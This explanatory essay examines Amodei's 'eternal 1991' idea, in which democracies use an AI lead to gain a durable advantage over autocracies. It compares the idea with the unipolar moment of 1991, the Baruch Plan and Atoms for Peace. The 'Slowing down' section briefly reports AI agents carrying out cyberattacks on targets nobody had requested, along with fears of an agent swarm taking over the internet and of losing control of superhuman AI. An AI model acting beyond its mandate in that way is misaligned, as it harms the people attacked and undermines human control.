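# "Eternal 1991": Could AI Superiority Give Democracies a Lasting Upper Hand?

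## What happened in 1991, and what would make it "eternal"?

"Eternal 1991" is Dario Amodei's phrase for a future in which better AI gives democracies a lasting upper hand over autocracies. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used the phrase in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay he published on his website in October 2024. Most of the essay is about what AI could do for medicine, mental health and poverty, but its fourth part, "Peace and governance", covers war and dictatorship. There Amodei proposes that a coalition of democracies take a clear lead in "powerful AI", meaning AI that is better than top human experts in most fields and runs as millions of copies. The coalition might then turn its lead into a durable advantage. Amodei describes an eternal 1991 as the optimistic outcome, in which "Fukuyama's dreams are realized".

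Amodei does not explain what happened in 1991 or which part of it he would like to keep. A lot happened that year, and some of it has lasted much better than the rest.

### The year itself

For four decades after the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union led rival blocs, each with enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other. The Soviet bloc began to collapse in 1989, when communist governments fell across Eastern Europe. By the start of 1991, Germany had reunified and the Soviet Union was all that remained of its bloc. It had fifteen republics under one government in Moscow, a huge army and a failing economy.

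The first big event of 1991 was the Gulf War. Iraq had invaded Kuwait in August 1990. In January 1991 an American-led coalition began bombing Iraqi forces, and in late February its ground troops drove them out of Kuwait in about a hundred hours. Iraq had one of the largest armies in the world, and many observers had expected a long and bloody fight. Moscow had been Iraq's main arms supplier for years, yet it had voted in the United Nations Security Council to authorize the use of force.

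In August a group of senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, tried to seize power to stop a treaty that would have given much of the central government's power to the republics. They confined the president, Mikhail Gorbachev, to his holiday house in Crimea and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, whom Russian voters had elected president of their republic two months earlier, climbed onto a tank and called for resistance. Crowds surrounded the Russian parliament, the troops did not storm it, and the coup collapsed within three days.

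The central government never recovered. Ukrainians voted for independence on December 1, and a week later the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus declared that the Soviet Union no longer existed. Gorbachev resigned on December 25. Fifteen independent states replaced the Soviet Union, and the United States no longer had an equal.

### Power, and how to count democracies

Political scientists call that situation unipolarity. Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth give the usual definition in *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences* (2009). A system is unipolar if it has only one "pole", a state that commands an especially large share of the world's resources and excels in every kind at once: population and territory, natural resources, the economy, the military and the competence of its institutions. The United States easily met this definition at the time, with over a quarter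 of the world's economic output in 2006 and close to half of its military spending. Other scholars reserve the word for a lead too great for anyone to offset.

The definition covers only material resources, not whether other countries obey the strongest state, admire it or copy its form of government. This is why Ikenberry and colleagues distinguish unipolarity from terms like "hegemony" and "empire".

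Balancing is what states do to offset a stronger power. They can balance hard, by building up arms and forming alliances, or softly, through diplomacy, institutions and economic measures, as France, Germany and Russia did when they opposed the American invasion of Iraq at the United Nations in 2003. Balance-of-power theory predicts that states will balance against concentrated power. In the 2000s, some scholars were puzzled to see so little balancing, while others thought it had already begun in milder forms. An eternal 1991 is a world in which balancing never starts or never works.

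The spread of democracy is harder to measure than military spending, and two organisations do much of the counting. V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), at the University of Gothenburg, draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. It sorts countries into closed autocracies, electoral autocracies (which hold elections that fall short of free and fair), electoral democracies and liberal democracies. An electoral democracy has free, fair and regular elections, a vote for every adult, and reasonably fair conditions for parties, media and civic groups. A liberal democracy also has courts and a legislature that restrain the government, and equal rights under the law. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman et al., 2026) counts 87 democracies at the end of 2025, 31 of them liberal, and 92 autocracies. Because some cases are borderline, the number of democracies could be anywhere from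 74 to 95. Freedom House (2026), an American organisation, gives each country 0 to 4 points on each of 25 questions about political rights and civil liberties, and rates it Free, Partly Free or Not Free. To qualify as an electoral democracy, a country needs 7 of the 12 points for elections, 20 of the 40 for political rights overall and 30 of the 60 for civil liberties. This test seems easier to pass than V-Dem's, since Democracy Without Borders reports that 106 countries meet it. The two organisations also disagree about some very large countries. V-Dem now classifies the United States as an electoral democracy, no longer a liberal one, and India as an electoral autocracy. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* still rates the United States Free, with 81 points out of 100, and rates India Partly Free, with 62.

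### Two texts older than 1991

Two famous pieces of writing stand behind the phrase, and oddly enough both appeared before the year it names.

The "dreams" are those of Francis Fukuyama, an American political scientist. Fukuyama (1989), in *Have we reached the end of history?*, suggested that the end of the Cold War might also be the end of humanity's long argument about how to govern itself, with Western liberal democracy as the final answer. By "history" he meant that argument, so wars, coups and bad governments could continue after it ended. He saw liberal democracy's victory as mainly one of ideas. The essay came out months before the Berlin Wall opened. He dropped the question mark from the title of his 1992 book, *The End of History and the Last Man*.

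Fifteen years later, in Project Syndicate's *The History at the End of History*, Fukuyama summarised the book's claim as being that a society that wanted to be modern had no alternative to a market economy and a democratic political system. Some societies would not want to be modern, and others would fail to build the institutions, but no rival system would give better results. His favourite illustration, in The American Interest's *The Clash of Cultures and American Hegemony* (2006), is a private conversation in Brazil. Lula, the leader of the left, had just lost the 1998 presidential election and expected global capitalism to break down. The winner, Fernando Henrique Cardoso, who had once belonged to the radical left himself, told him that the Berlin Wall and the Soviet Union were gone and that "there is no historical alternative now". Lula later won the presidency and governed within the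 system.

In 2006, Fukuyama responded to people who had used his thesis to support the Iraq war. He wrote that he had never tied the spread of democracy to American action, least of all to military force. He thought outside powers could help, mainly by being successful examples, but a transition had to come from a society that wanted one. He even thought the European Union, which tries to put shared law above national sovereignty, looked more like the end of history than the United States did.

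Charles Krauthammer, a newspaper columnist, made the claim about power in *The Unipolar Moment* (1990). He adapted it from a lecture he gave that September, when Iraqi troops were in Kuwait, fifteen months before the Soviet Union dissolved. He argued that the Gulf crisis had already shown that the world had only one dominant power. Only the United States had the military, diplomatic, political and economic means to be decisive in any conflict it chose to enter, and its allies followed its lead. Most commentators at the time expected a world of several great powers, including Japan and Germany. In *The Unipolar Moment Revisited*, Krauthammer recalled that people took his view for either wild optimism or American arrogance.

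Krauthammer wanted the United States to use its power to keep order and, above all, to disarm small, hostile states that were acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. He thought the alternative to unipolarity was chaos. His article makes no case for spreading democracy.

Krauthammer did not expect this "moment" to last. He thought equals of the United States would appear in "perhaps another generation or so". The moment might last three or four decades, or only one if Americans wrecked their economy. Counted from 1990, the longer estimate ends between 2020 and 2030. He did not believe that foreign commitments would ruin the country, because it was spending 5.4 percent of its national product on defence, about half the share under President Kennedy. He worried more about low savings, poor schools and a public that wanted to withdraw from world affairs.

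Later writers sometimes expected unipolarity to last longer, but they still expected it to end. The New Republic's *The Lonely Superpower*, from mid-1991, put the return of several great powers "decades away". According to *Unrest Assured*, a later article, the political scientist William Wohlforth disagreed in 1999 with colleagues who thought unipolarity would soon end, arguing that no state was likely to match the United States for "many decades". In 2009, Wohlforth and his co-authors wrote that unipolarity would eventually give way to another distribution of power. Writers disagree about whether it already has. Wohlforth and Stephen Brooks have argued that the United States remains far ahead of every other country, while a reply on the Cato Institute's site calls unipolarity "an artifact of the past".

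### Which 1991 should last?

So "1991" can stand for a distribution of power, for a victory of ideas, or simply for the collapse of a rival. Amodei runs them together. The upper hand is Krauthammer's subject and the dreams are Fukuyama's. The rival's exit comes just before, in the hope that isolated autocracies will at some point do better by giving up the contest and taking what the coalition offers. (This is already some way from the real 1991, when the Soviet Union did not strike a bargain and live on under it. It ceased to exist.)

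Any one of these could last without the others. American primacy, for example, could in principle last a century without turning a single autocracy into a democracy. At the height of its power, the United States worked well with autocrats. The coalition that fought Iraq included Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Syria, none of them a democracy, and its victory restored Kuwait's emir to his throne.

Liberal democracy could also prevail without a single dominant power. If India grew as strong as the United States and both were flourishing liberal democracies, unipolarity would be over and Fukuyama would have been right. The two goals of keeping one democracy dominant and spreading democratic ideas may even conflict. Fukuyama ended his 2006 piece by asking whether America's lopsided power had made it inevitable that the country would damage its standing as a bearer of democratic ideals. He suggested that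 a democracy with no equals is increasingly tempted to use its power without restraint, and that a more even distribution of power would force it to be prudent.

The Soviet Union's collapse is the only part of 1991 that has proved permanent so far, and it has guaranteed little. Freedom House gives Russia, the largest successor state, 12 points out of 100 for political rights and civil liberties. It gives 9 to China, whose Communist Party kept power through 1991.

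Another difference is that the pole of 1991 was one country with one government and one army, while Amodei's is a group of democracies that would have to agree on how to use their lead. Krauthammer was dismissive of such groups and regarded the Gulf coalition as an American operation presented as a multilateral one. If he was right about how coalitions work, an eternal 1991 would in practice mean lasting American primacy, supported by allies. Some readers have understood it in roughly that sense. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* describes the essay's vision as perhaps including "the long-term hegemony of Western democracies", which goes well beyond an upper hand.

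The new part of "eternal 1991" is the word "eternal". The people who announced the unipolar moment expected it to pass, even though the American lead was perhaps the largest in modern history. So the example of 1991 cannot by itself show that a lead would last. AI would have to provide something that aircraft carriers and a large economy did not. Amodei asks only that the coalition gain a clear advantage, "even just a temporary one", but the case for "eternal" depends almost entirely on his next claim, that the coalition may be able to make this advantage durable.

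### Amodei's own doubts

Amodei is less confident here than the phrase "eternal 1991" suggests on its own. He opens this part of the essay with a list of disappointments. Technology and economic growth have tended to bring democracy and peace, but he calls the trend very loose, with frequent and recent backsliding. Fukuyama's final triumph of liberal democracy "hasn't happened yet". American policymakers once believed that free trade would liberalize China as it grew richer, but that "very much didn't happen", and he sees a second Cold War coming instead. The internet, which many expected to weaken dictators, may have helped them.

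He doesn't expect AI to advance democracy by its nature, either. He thinks it will cure diseases more or less as a matter of course, because no opponent is trying to prevent the cures. Politics has opposing sides, and AI can help both. If anything, he thinks it favors autocrats, who can use better propaganda and surveillance. He calls the triumph of liberal democracy "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely".

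Amodei therefore thinks AI might favour democracy everywhere only if democracies already control the strongest AI. It could then, for instance, get uncensored information to people whose governments can no longer block it. In his view, the coalition has to win the contest for power before democratic ideas have a chance to spread. Fukuyama, by contrast, thought liberal democracy prevailed because nobody had a better idea, and that American power at most helped.

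## How is AI superiority meant to produce a lasting democratic order?

The plan itself takes up about two paragraphs of *Machines of Loving Grace*, with a few more on what might happen inside countries. Amodei calls it an "entente strategy" and offers it as his "current guess". He has two reasons for wanting democracies to be ahead when powerful AI arrives. Autocracies might otherwise overpower them, and autocracies might also use AI to abuse their own people. His plan has seven steps:

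1. The democracies secure the supply chain for AI, scale up their models quickly, and keep chips and chip-making equipment away from their adversaries.
2. This gives them a clear lead in powerful AI, though perhaps only a temporary one.
3. They use the lead to achieve "robust military superiority". Amodei calls this the stick.
4. They share the benefits of AI with countries that support their strategy to promote democracy. This is the carrot, which he compares to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered civilian nuclear technology to other countries.
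5. More and more countries take the offer, until even the worst adversaries, now isolated, do better by giving up the contest.
6. The democracies turn their superiority in AI into a durable advantage.
7. Greater wealth and free information gradually make countries more democratic from within.

Amodei argues for some of these steps and assumes others. He puts by far the most effort into the last one. He expects people who are healthier and better educated to want more say in how they live, and he thinks uncensored information can undermine repressive governments, which survive partly by keeping people from finding out how many others are unhappy too. He imagines every dissident carrying an AI with the skills of Srđa Popović, who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević's government in Serbia. Even so, he claims only "a good chance" of success and expects a long fight.

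Amodei also briefly argues that adversaries would surrender to get the benefits and avoid a war they expected to lose. This is a good argument if their rulers care mainly about their countries' wealth and safety. A ruler who cares mainly about staying in power might see it differently, since the coalition openly aims to promote democracy. Such a ruler would also have to trust the coalition to keep its word after he had fallen too far behind to punish it for cheating. And the plan depends on him letting the lead grow rather than, for example, attacking the factories in Taiwan that make most of the world's best chips. Amodei does not discuss these problems, beyond remarking that balancing the carrot and stick will take "extraordinarily wise decisions".

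The middle steps of the plan have the least support. Amodei assumes that controlling chips will produce a lead in AI and that this lead will produce military superiority. The second assumption is a little surprising, because elsewhere in the essay he emphasises how much the physical world slows intelligence down. In a footnote he accepts that AI will probably help to build better AI, but he thinks the effect will be "smaller than you might imagine" because factors other than intelligence will eventually limit it.

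For the durable advantage, he gives no reason at all, beyond saying that it may be possible.

There are at least two ways to fill this gap. The lead might last for technical reasons, if whoever has the best AI can also improve it fastest. Democracies would then have to stay ahead for as long as they want the upper hand. Or it might last for political reasons, if rivals accept the bargain and stop trying to catch up. In that case, democracies only have to stay ahead long enough to make a deal and set up some way of enforcing it, which would explain why Amodei thinks a temporary lead could be enough.

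### The RAND paper

In another footnote, Amodei cites a forthcoming paper that might supply the missing reasons. He writes that its title is "entente strategy", that it comes from RAND, an American research institute with long ties to the US military, and that it lays out roughly the same plan. RAND does not seem to have published a paper with that title in the two years since, though it may have released the paper under another name.

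RAND's *Infinite Potential* uses the word "entente" for something close to the opposite of Amodei's plan. It describes an exercise in which participants advised the US government on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work about as well as people. Participants who worried most about safety favoured steps that could sacrifice some of America's advantage over China to reach an entente, while those who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's.

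Other RAND authors doubt that reaching AGI first would be decisive. *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* compares the competition to a marathon in which countries try to spread AI through their economies, and criticises American security officials for training for a sprint. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, set out six model strategies and warn that AI may take longer to change the balance of world power than some enthusiasts think. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to focus on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whoever gets there first, and say explicitly that their strategy is not meant to win the race.

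Many people at RAND disagree with one another, so this does not mean that RAND rejected the entente strategy. But the detailed public case for the strategy has come from Amodei and his company.

### Why would the lead last?

Amodei gave the technical reason three months after the first essay, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had released a model that came close to the best American ones. Amodei argued that US export controls on chips mattered more than ever, although some commentators had concluded from the release that the controls had failed. If China gets millions of advanced chips, he wrote, both China and the United States will have powerful AI, and the world will be "bipolar". If it doesn't, only the United States and its allies will have such models, and the world will be "unipolar", at least for a while.

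Amodei does not expect the bipolar world to be balanced. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him as saying that China could direct "more talent, capital, and focus" to military uses of AI even if the two countries' models were equally good. With its huge industrial base, China might then take a commanding lead in everything. Amodei wants superiority rather than a standoff like that of the Cold War because he sees parity itself as dangerous.

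In the unipolar world, the lead might last because AI can help to make smarter AI (recursive self-improvement). The leading side would improve faster and pull further ahead. Amodei hedges this heavily, writing that it is "unclear whether the unipolar world will last" and that there is "at least the possibility" of a temporary lead becoming a durable one. He also uses "unipolar" more narrowly than political scientists do, since a China without powerful AI would still have its factories, population and nuclear weapons, at least at first.

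A year later, in January 2026, Amodei argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that better AI could give a country military superiority. He asked readers to imagine a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate, working for one government's armed forces. They could design and coordinate swarms of millions of drones, break into almost any computer, and advise on strategy as a "virtual Bismarck". If nobody else had anything similar, he thought a war would be like one between humans and mice.

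Amodei is not sure that nuclear weapons would still deter an attack by a country with powerful AI. The AI might find a way to locate nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. He admits that none of this may be feasible, but argues that the stakes are too high to rely on that. A small chance that AI can defeat nuclear deterrence is a good reason to worry about China getting powerful AI first. But the entente strategy also needs China to give in if America gets it first, and a small chance is a poor reason to expect that of a country with its own nuclear weapons.

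Amodei also warns that self-improvement may let the leader increase its lead and become hard to catch, so "we need to make sure it is not an authoritarian country" that starts this loop first. He thinks democracies that achieved predominance could defend themselves against autocracies, contain them and limit their worst uses of AI. Containment was America's Cold War policy of living with the Soviet Union while keeping it from expanding. The outcome he describes therefore sounds more like the Cold War than the Soviet collapse in 1991.

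In its May 2026 policy paper *2028*, Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones, and thought that better policy might "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months. In the paper's good scenario, Chinese companies would not match America's 2028 models until 2029 or 2030. Democracies would use that time to set the rules for AI, and could get "favorable terms" from authoritarian states.

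In the paper, Anthropic expects an "ongoing contest for advantage" with no point at which one side has won for good. Advantage depends on how good the models are, how widely each country uses them, who sells them to the rest of the world, and which societies stay stable as AI changes their economies. China could come out ahead with slightly worse models if it put them to work faster. But in the good scenario, the American lead reinforces itself. It makes the United States a more attractive partner, more partners mean a bigger market and more influence over the rules, and talent keeps moving to where the best models are. Anthropic adds that an advantage in computing power compounds into better algorithms.

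The idea that the advantage compounds does not fit very well with the idea that there is no finish line. If the advantage compounds, the gap eventually becomes too large to close, which would amount to a finish line. If there is no finish line, the lead lasts only as long as someone defends it. Anthropic's recommendations suit the second view better. It wants governments to stop chip smuggling, block Chinese companies' access to foreign data centers, promote exports of American AI, and prevent "distillation attacks", in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of a rival's without permission. Governments would have to keep up most of these measures year after year, and a new administration could drop them.

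In the paper's good scenario, every frontier AI company is American. The allies supply important parts of the chip industry and help set the rules, but they build none of the leading models.

### Does repression at home mean danger abroad?

All of these versions treat an autocracy with powerful AI as a danger to other countries. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an article in Current Affairs, disputes this, arguing that authoritarianism is an internal characteristic of a country and doesn't make it a threat to others. Amodei himself concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression by their government. The article argues that Americans deciding which countries to fear should ask whether a state is "aggressive", not whether it is "autocratic".

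This seems logically right, and history doesn't support the inference either. Democracies have rarely, if ever, fought each other, but they have fought many wars against autocracies and started some of them, including the Iraq War in 2003.

Amodei says he singles out China because it comes second in AI, is the country most likely to overtake the United States, and already runs a high-tech surveillance state, not because he is hostile to it. His case that a repressive China would also be a danger abroad is partly about capability. If China's army alone had a "country of geniuses", he argues, nobody else could resist it. But this would be equally true of any country whose army alone had one, and people in Beijing can make the same argument about the United States.

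He has more evidence when he turns to the Chinese government's actions abroad. He mentions cyberattacks on Taiwan, exports of surveillance technology to other autocracies, and propaganda that China is believed to spread through TikTok. Anthropic adds the hacking of governments and companies around the world, and military strategists who see AI as the way to overtake the American armed forces. Current Affairs asks for this kind of evidence, although most of it falls far short of conquest. It also concerns only one government and wouldn't apply to an autocracy that kept to itself.

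A third argument could connect the two more directly, though Amodei applies it only to repression. Dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Powerful AI would remove this limit. It might remove it in war too, since a ruler with an army of drones would not have to worry about mutiny, and an autocrat already has less to fear from voters. But drones would also remove part of the restraint on democratic leaders, and Amodei ranks democracies that are competitive in AI as the next most serious danger after the Chinese Communist Party.

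Even if Current Affairs is right, Amodei has another reason to want democracies ahead, which is to protect people inside autocracies. He fears a world divided into spheres, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where the powers cannot conquer one another and their populations can never overthrow them. That humanitarian concern is serious, but a government that seeks military superiority to change how another country treats its own citizens needs a different justification from one that is defending itself, and its rival is likely to see the policy as aggression.

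### A coalition for the whole world

The 2024 essay only sketches the coalition. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, describes it in more detail. Members would share chips and chip-making equipment and deny them to adversaries. They would coordinate their safety rules, defend one another, spread AI's benefits to poorer countries, and work together if AI caused mass unemployment. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs.

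The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and gradually admit others willing to meet its standards. "Ideally, the entire world would eventually join." If some regimes refused, the coalition would be in the best position to "contain and outcompete" them.

In 2024, countries were to earn the carrot by supporting a strategy to promote democracy. In 2026, they have to meet standards, and the political ones concern how governments use AI. Amodei still wants the most powerful nations to be democracies, "or at least that strong protections exist against AI-driven repression". The second option leaves some room for a country that has no free elections but accepts limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its ruler might find these terms much easier to accept than a strategy that would replace him, but the result would be some way short of the worldwide liberal democracy Fukuyama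 envisaged.

None of the terms Amodei lists would stop a coalition member from attacking a country outside it. This omission is odd if the worry is aggression, as Current Affairs says it should be.

The stick is larger than before in this essay, where the virtual country has 100 million geniuses, with 10 million each for military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research, intelligence and science, and many left over. Amodei suggests that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. But a month earlier, his company had hoped for a lead of one to two years. That might also be enough, but he does not explain how the advantage grows with the length of the lead. The bargain depends on this, because a rival that expects to be one year behind may prefer to keep competing.

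### Slowing down

The first step of the original plan included "scaling quickly", which critics attacked from the start. Within days, Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns on AI risk, replied in *The Hopium Wars* that if the West raced for AGI, China would almost certainly race too, and both would cut corners on safety. He argued that the winner would lose control along with everyone else, because nobody knew how to control AI smarter than people. He called this a "suicide race" and predicted an "eternal 1984", with a non-human Big Brother, instead of an eternal 1991.

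*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the premises of those who want to race. They assume that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. The paper accepts this for the sake of argument and concludes that the race would then be extremely dangerous. One reason is that the more decisive the advantage, the more a country that is losing has to gain from sabotage or a desperate attack.

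Amodei has since moved part of the way toward these critics. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that companies must improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was playing a growing role in building the next generation of AI. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

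He proposed three measures. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of ongoing access employees have. Anthropic committed to do this on its own. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law prevented this. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify compliance.

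Amodei still worries that if careful companies don't build AI, it will end up in the hands of authoritarian powers, and he wants to pace its development without sacrificing the United States' lead. But he now wants to use that lead to make time for safety work. He thinks "an extra year or two" of this work could greatly reduce the danger, and that is about as long as the lead Anthropic hoped to lock in. Democracies could therefore use up their entire lead if they slowed down alone. They could keep it if China agreed to slow down too, but they would then need cooperation from a country they were still trying to contain.

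Slowing down also weakens the best argument for a durable advantage, which in January 2025 was that the lead would last because AI would build better AI. By September 2026 this was happening, and Amodei thought companies should pursue such recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all". A coalition that holds it back for safety loses some of the advantage that was meant to keep rivals from catching up.

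Neither Anthropic's May paper nor the June essay on the coalition uses the phrase "eternal 1991". When they mention something that might last forever, it is usually dictatorship. In June Amodei warned of "potentially permanent forms of autocratic repression", and much of what he and his company ask for is meant to prevent this. In a February 2025 statement on the Paris AI summit, Anthropic already wanted democracies to lead and authoritarian countries not to use AI to "establish global military dominance". Preventing a permanent autocratic victory is a more modest goal than winning a permanent democratic one. It might only require several powers that could each defend themselves, although Amodei doubts that such a balance would hold or do much for people living under dictators.

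The larger hope still appears in Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, which raises the possibility that powerful AI will make autocracy as unworkable as the industrial revolution made feudalism, because the danger of AI-enabled tyranny is too great for people to accept. This is the closest his later essays come to Fukuyama's claim that liberal democracy has no serious rival. But he offers it as a "stronger version" of his position that someone might hold. It also explains only why people should reject autocracy, and an autocrat with powerful AI may not give them the choice.

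In the remaining, political route to a durable advantage, rivals decide that the coalition's terms are better than continuing to compete. This route doesn't require runaway technology or a permanent lead, but the current Chinese government, or a later one, would have to accept lasting inferiority in the technology that Amodei expects to be the main source of military and economic power.

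## Have rivals taken such a bargain before?

The plan relies on an isolated adversary deciding that giving up is its best choice, and in only one of the three closest precedents did an adversary give up. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up if every other country agreed not to build any. The Soviet Union refused. From 1953 the United States shared civilian nuclear technology with much of the world under Atoms for Peace, the analogy Amodei himself uses. In the late 1980s the Soviet Union gave up its contest with the West, but the West's technological lead is only part of the reason.

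### The nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The historian David Holloway writes in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that President Truman used the bomb mainly to make Japan surrender, but also believed it would help him deal with Stalin. Stalin took the bombing as a move against the Soviet Union. On August 20, 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, he signed a decree that turned a small Soviet research effort into a crash programme.

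The American offer came ten months later, on June 14, 1946, when the financier Bernard Baruch presented it to a United Nations commission. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed an international authority that would own or manage all nuclear work that could endanger world security, inspect the rest and promote peaceful uses. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and hand over its know-how. Countries that cheated would face swift punishment that no great power could veto.

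In one way this was a better offer than Amodei's, because the United States promised to give up its bombs, whereas his coalition would keep its military superiority after its rivals accepted.

But under the Baruch Plan, the United States promised to give up its atomic weapons last. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that the plan started with a survey of Soviet resources, so the United States could learn Soviet secrets and then back out, having given up very little. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets' only leverage was American ignorance of their research and uranium, and that Baruch was asking them to give it up before the United States decided whether to go ahead. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted the reverse order, with countries first banning atomic weapons and destroying them within three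 months. He also wanted to keep the veto.

According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Soviets also argued that no negotiation could be fair while the United States could use its atomic monopoly to coerce others. A Soviet physicist who advised the delegation expected the United States to control the new authority in practice. The entente strategy has the same difficulty, since the democracies' superiority would also make their offer hard for rivals to trust.

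Better terms might not have persuaded the Soviets to agree. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Holloway uses Stalin's cables to show that Stalin followed the talks closely and even approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies. But Stalin also wanted to deny the Americans any political gain from their monopoly, and his bomb programme never paused. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up his bomb, because he knew Truman would not give up his. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, another Soviet diplomat told one of Baruch's aides at the time that his country wanted "freedom to pursue its own policies".

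Washington was hardly more serious. Zaidi and Dafoe think that by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. In December ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's proposals while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but the plan failed because the Soviet Union was certain to veto it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union made another proposal in 1947, which also failed. Writing in the IAEA Bulletin (1986), a former adviser to the French delegation compared that proposal to the later Non-Proliferation Treaty.

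Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that a deal was possible without radically different circumstances. It might have been possible if the Soviet Union had been willing to accept junior status, which is roughly what Amodei needs from China. It might also have been possible under parity, because two equal powers could more easily have found a symmetrical bargain. Later history seems to support the point about parity, which is awkward for a strategy whose first aim is to prevent it. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first treaties limiting long-range nuclear missiles and missile defences in 1972, when the Soviets had largely caught up.

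Amodei could rightly reply that the atomic monopoly was never the "robust military superiority" he has in mind. The United States had 2 bombs in 1945, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. Paul Avey's *The Soviet Union versus the United States* reports that until mid-1948 the country had only 30 to 35 aircraft that could carry them, and a crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb. American planners expected the Red Army to overrun most of Western Europe within months. In May 1949 a military committee concluded that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union.

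Even this modest stick had some effect. Avey thinks it helps to explain why Stalin dropped his demand for an occupation zone in Japan, took his troops out of Iran in 1946, and let his blockade of West Berlin fail rather than fight, though he admits there is little direct evidence of how Stalin weighed the bomb during the blockade. But the bomb did little for American diplomats. Stalin was afraid that compromise would look like weakness, so he adopted a policy of "tenacity and steadfastness", and communist parties took full control of Eastern Europe in these years. Holloway also notes that Truman never explicitly threatened the Soviet Union with nuclear attack. A democracy may be reluctant to use its stick even as a threat, in which case it can deter an attack but not make anyone surrender.

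The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949. Two senior American science officials had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, but few people in Washington believed them. According to a popular joke, the Russians couldn't deliver an atomic bomb in a suitcase because they didn't know how to make a suitcase. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart.

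The American nuclear monopoly lasted about four years, twice as long as the longest AI lead that Anthropic hopes to secure. It probably helped to contain the Soviet Union, but it gave Stalin no reason to stop competing and a strong reason to build his own bomb quickly.

### Atoms for Peace

The United States had lost its nuclear monopoly years before President Eisenhower announced Atoms for Peace at the United Nations on December 8, 1953. He proposed that the nuclear powers, including the Soviet Union, give some of their uranium to an international agency, which would use it for medicine, farming and electricity. But most of the sharing happened through agreements between pairs of countries. The United States changed its law in 1954 and then supplied dozens of governments with research reactors, fuel and training. The agency, the IAEA, opened in 1957 and became better known for inspections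 than for supplying uranium.

The conditions were fairly light. Recipient governments promised not to use the help for weapons and accepted some inspection. At first, they did not have to give up the right to build a bomb by other means. They also did not have to promote democracy, and Iran under the shah and South Africa under apartheid both took part. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements from 1950 to 2000 and found that countries gave this help to strengthen their allies and to court the enemies of their enemies. Democracies also favoured other democracies. The help therefore went mostly to countries that the supplier already had a reason to support.

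The Soviet Union, the main adversary, did not take the bargain. It set up its own programme and offered reactors to China and its allies in Eastern Europe. This gave other countries a second supplier to choose from, as Chinese AI might today.

Atoms for Peace may also have helped spread nuclear weapons, which it was meant to contain. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, found that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to acquire weapons, especially if they later faced a security threat. Even training scientists or providing a research reactor raised the odds. The help made a bomb cheaper to build and made governments more confident that they could build one.

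Four scholars replied to him in *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). One of them, Matthew Kroenig, had found in his own research that the danger came from "sensitive" help, such as weapon designs or uranium enrichment plants, rather than from ordinary civilian aid. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because a government already considering a bomb has an extra reason to ask for a reactor.

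In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller accepted that nuclear energy programmes make a country more able to build a bomb, but argued that they also create political obstacles. Foreign governments watch such a country more closely, and it has more to lose if they cut off its fuel and equipment. The United States used this kind of leverage in the 1970s to press South Korea and Taiwan to abandon work that could have led to weapons. Both also depended on the United States for protection.

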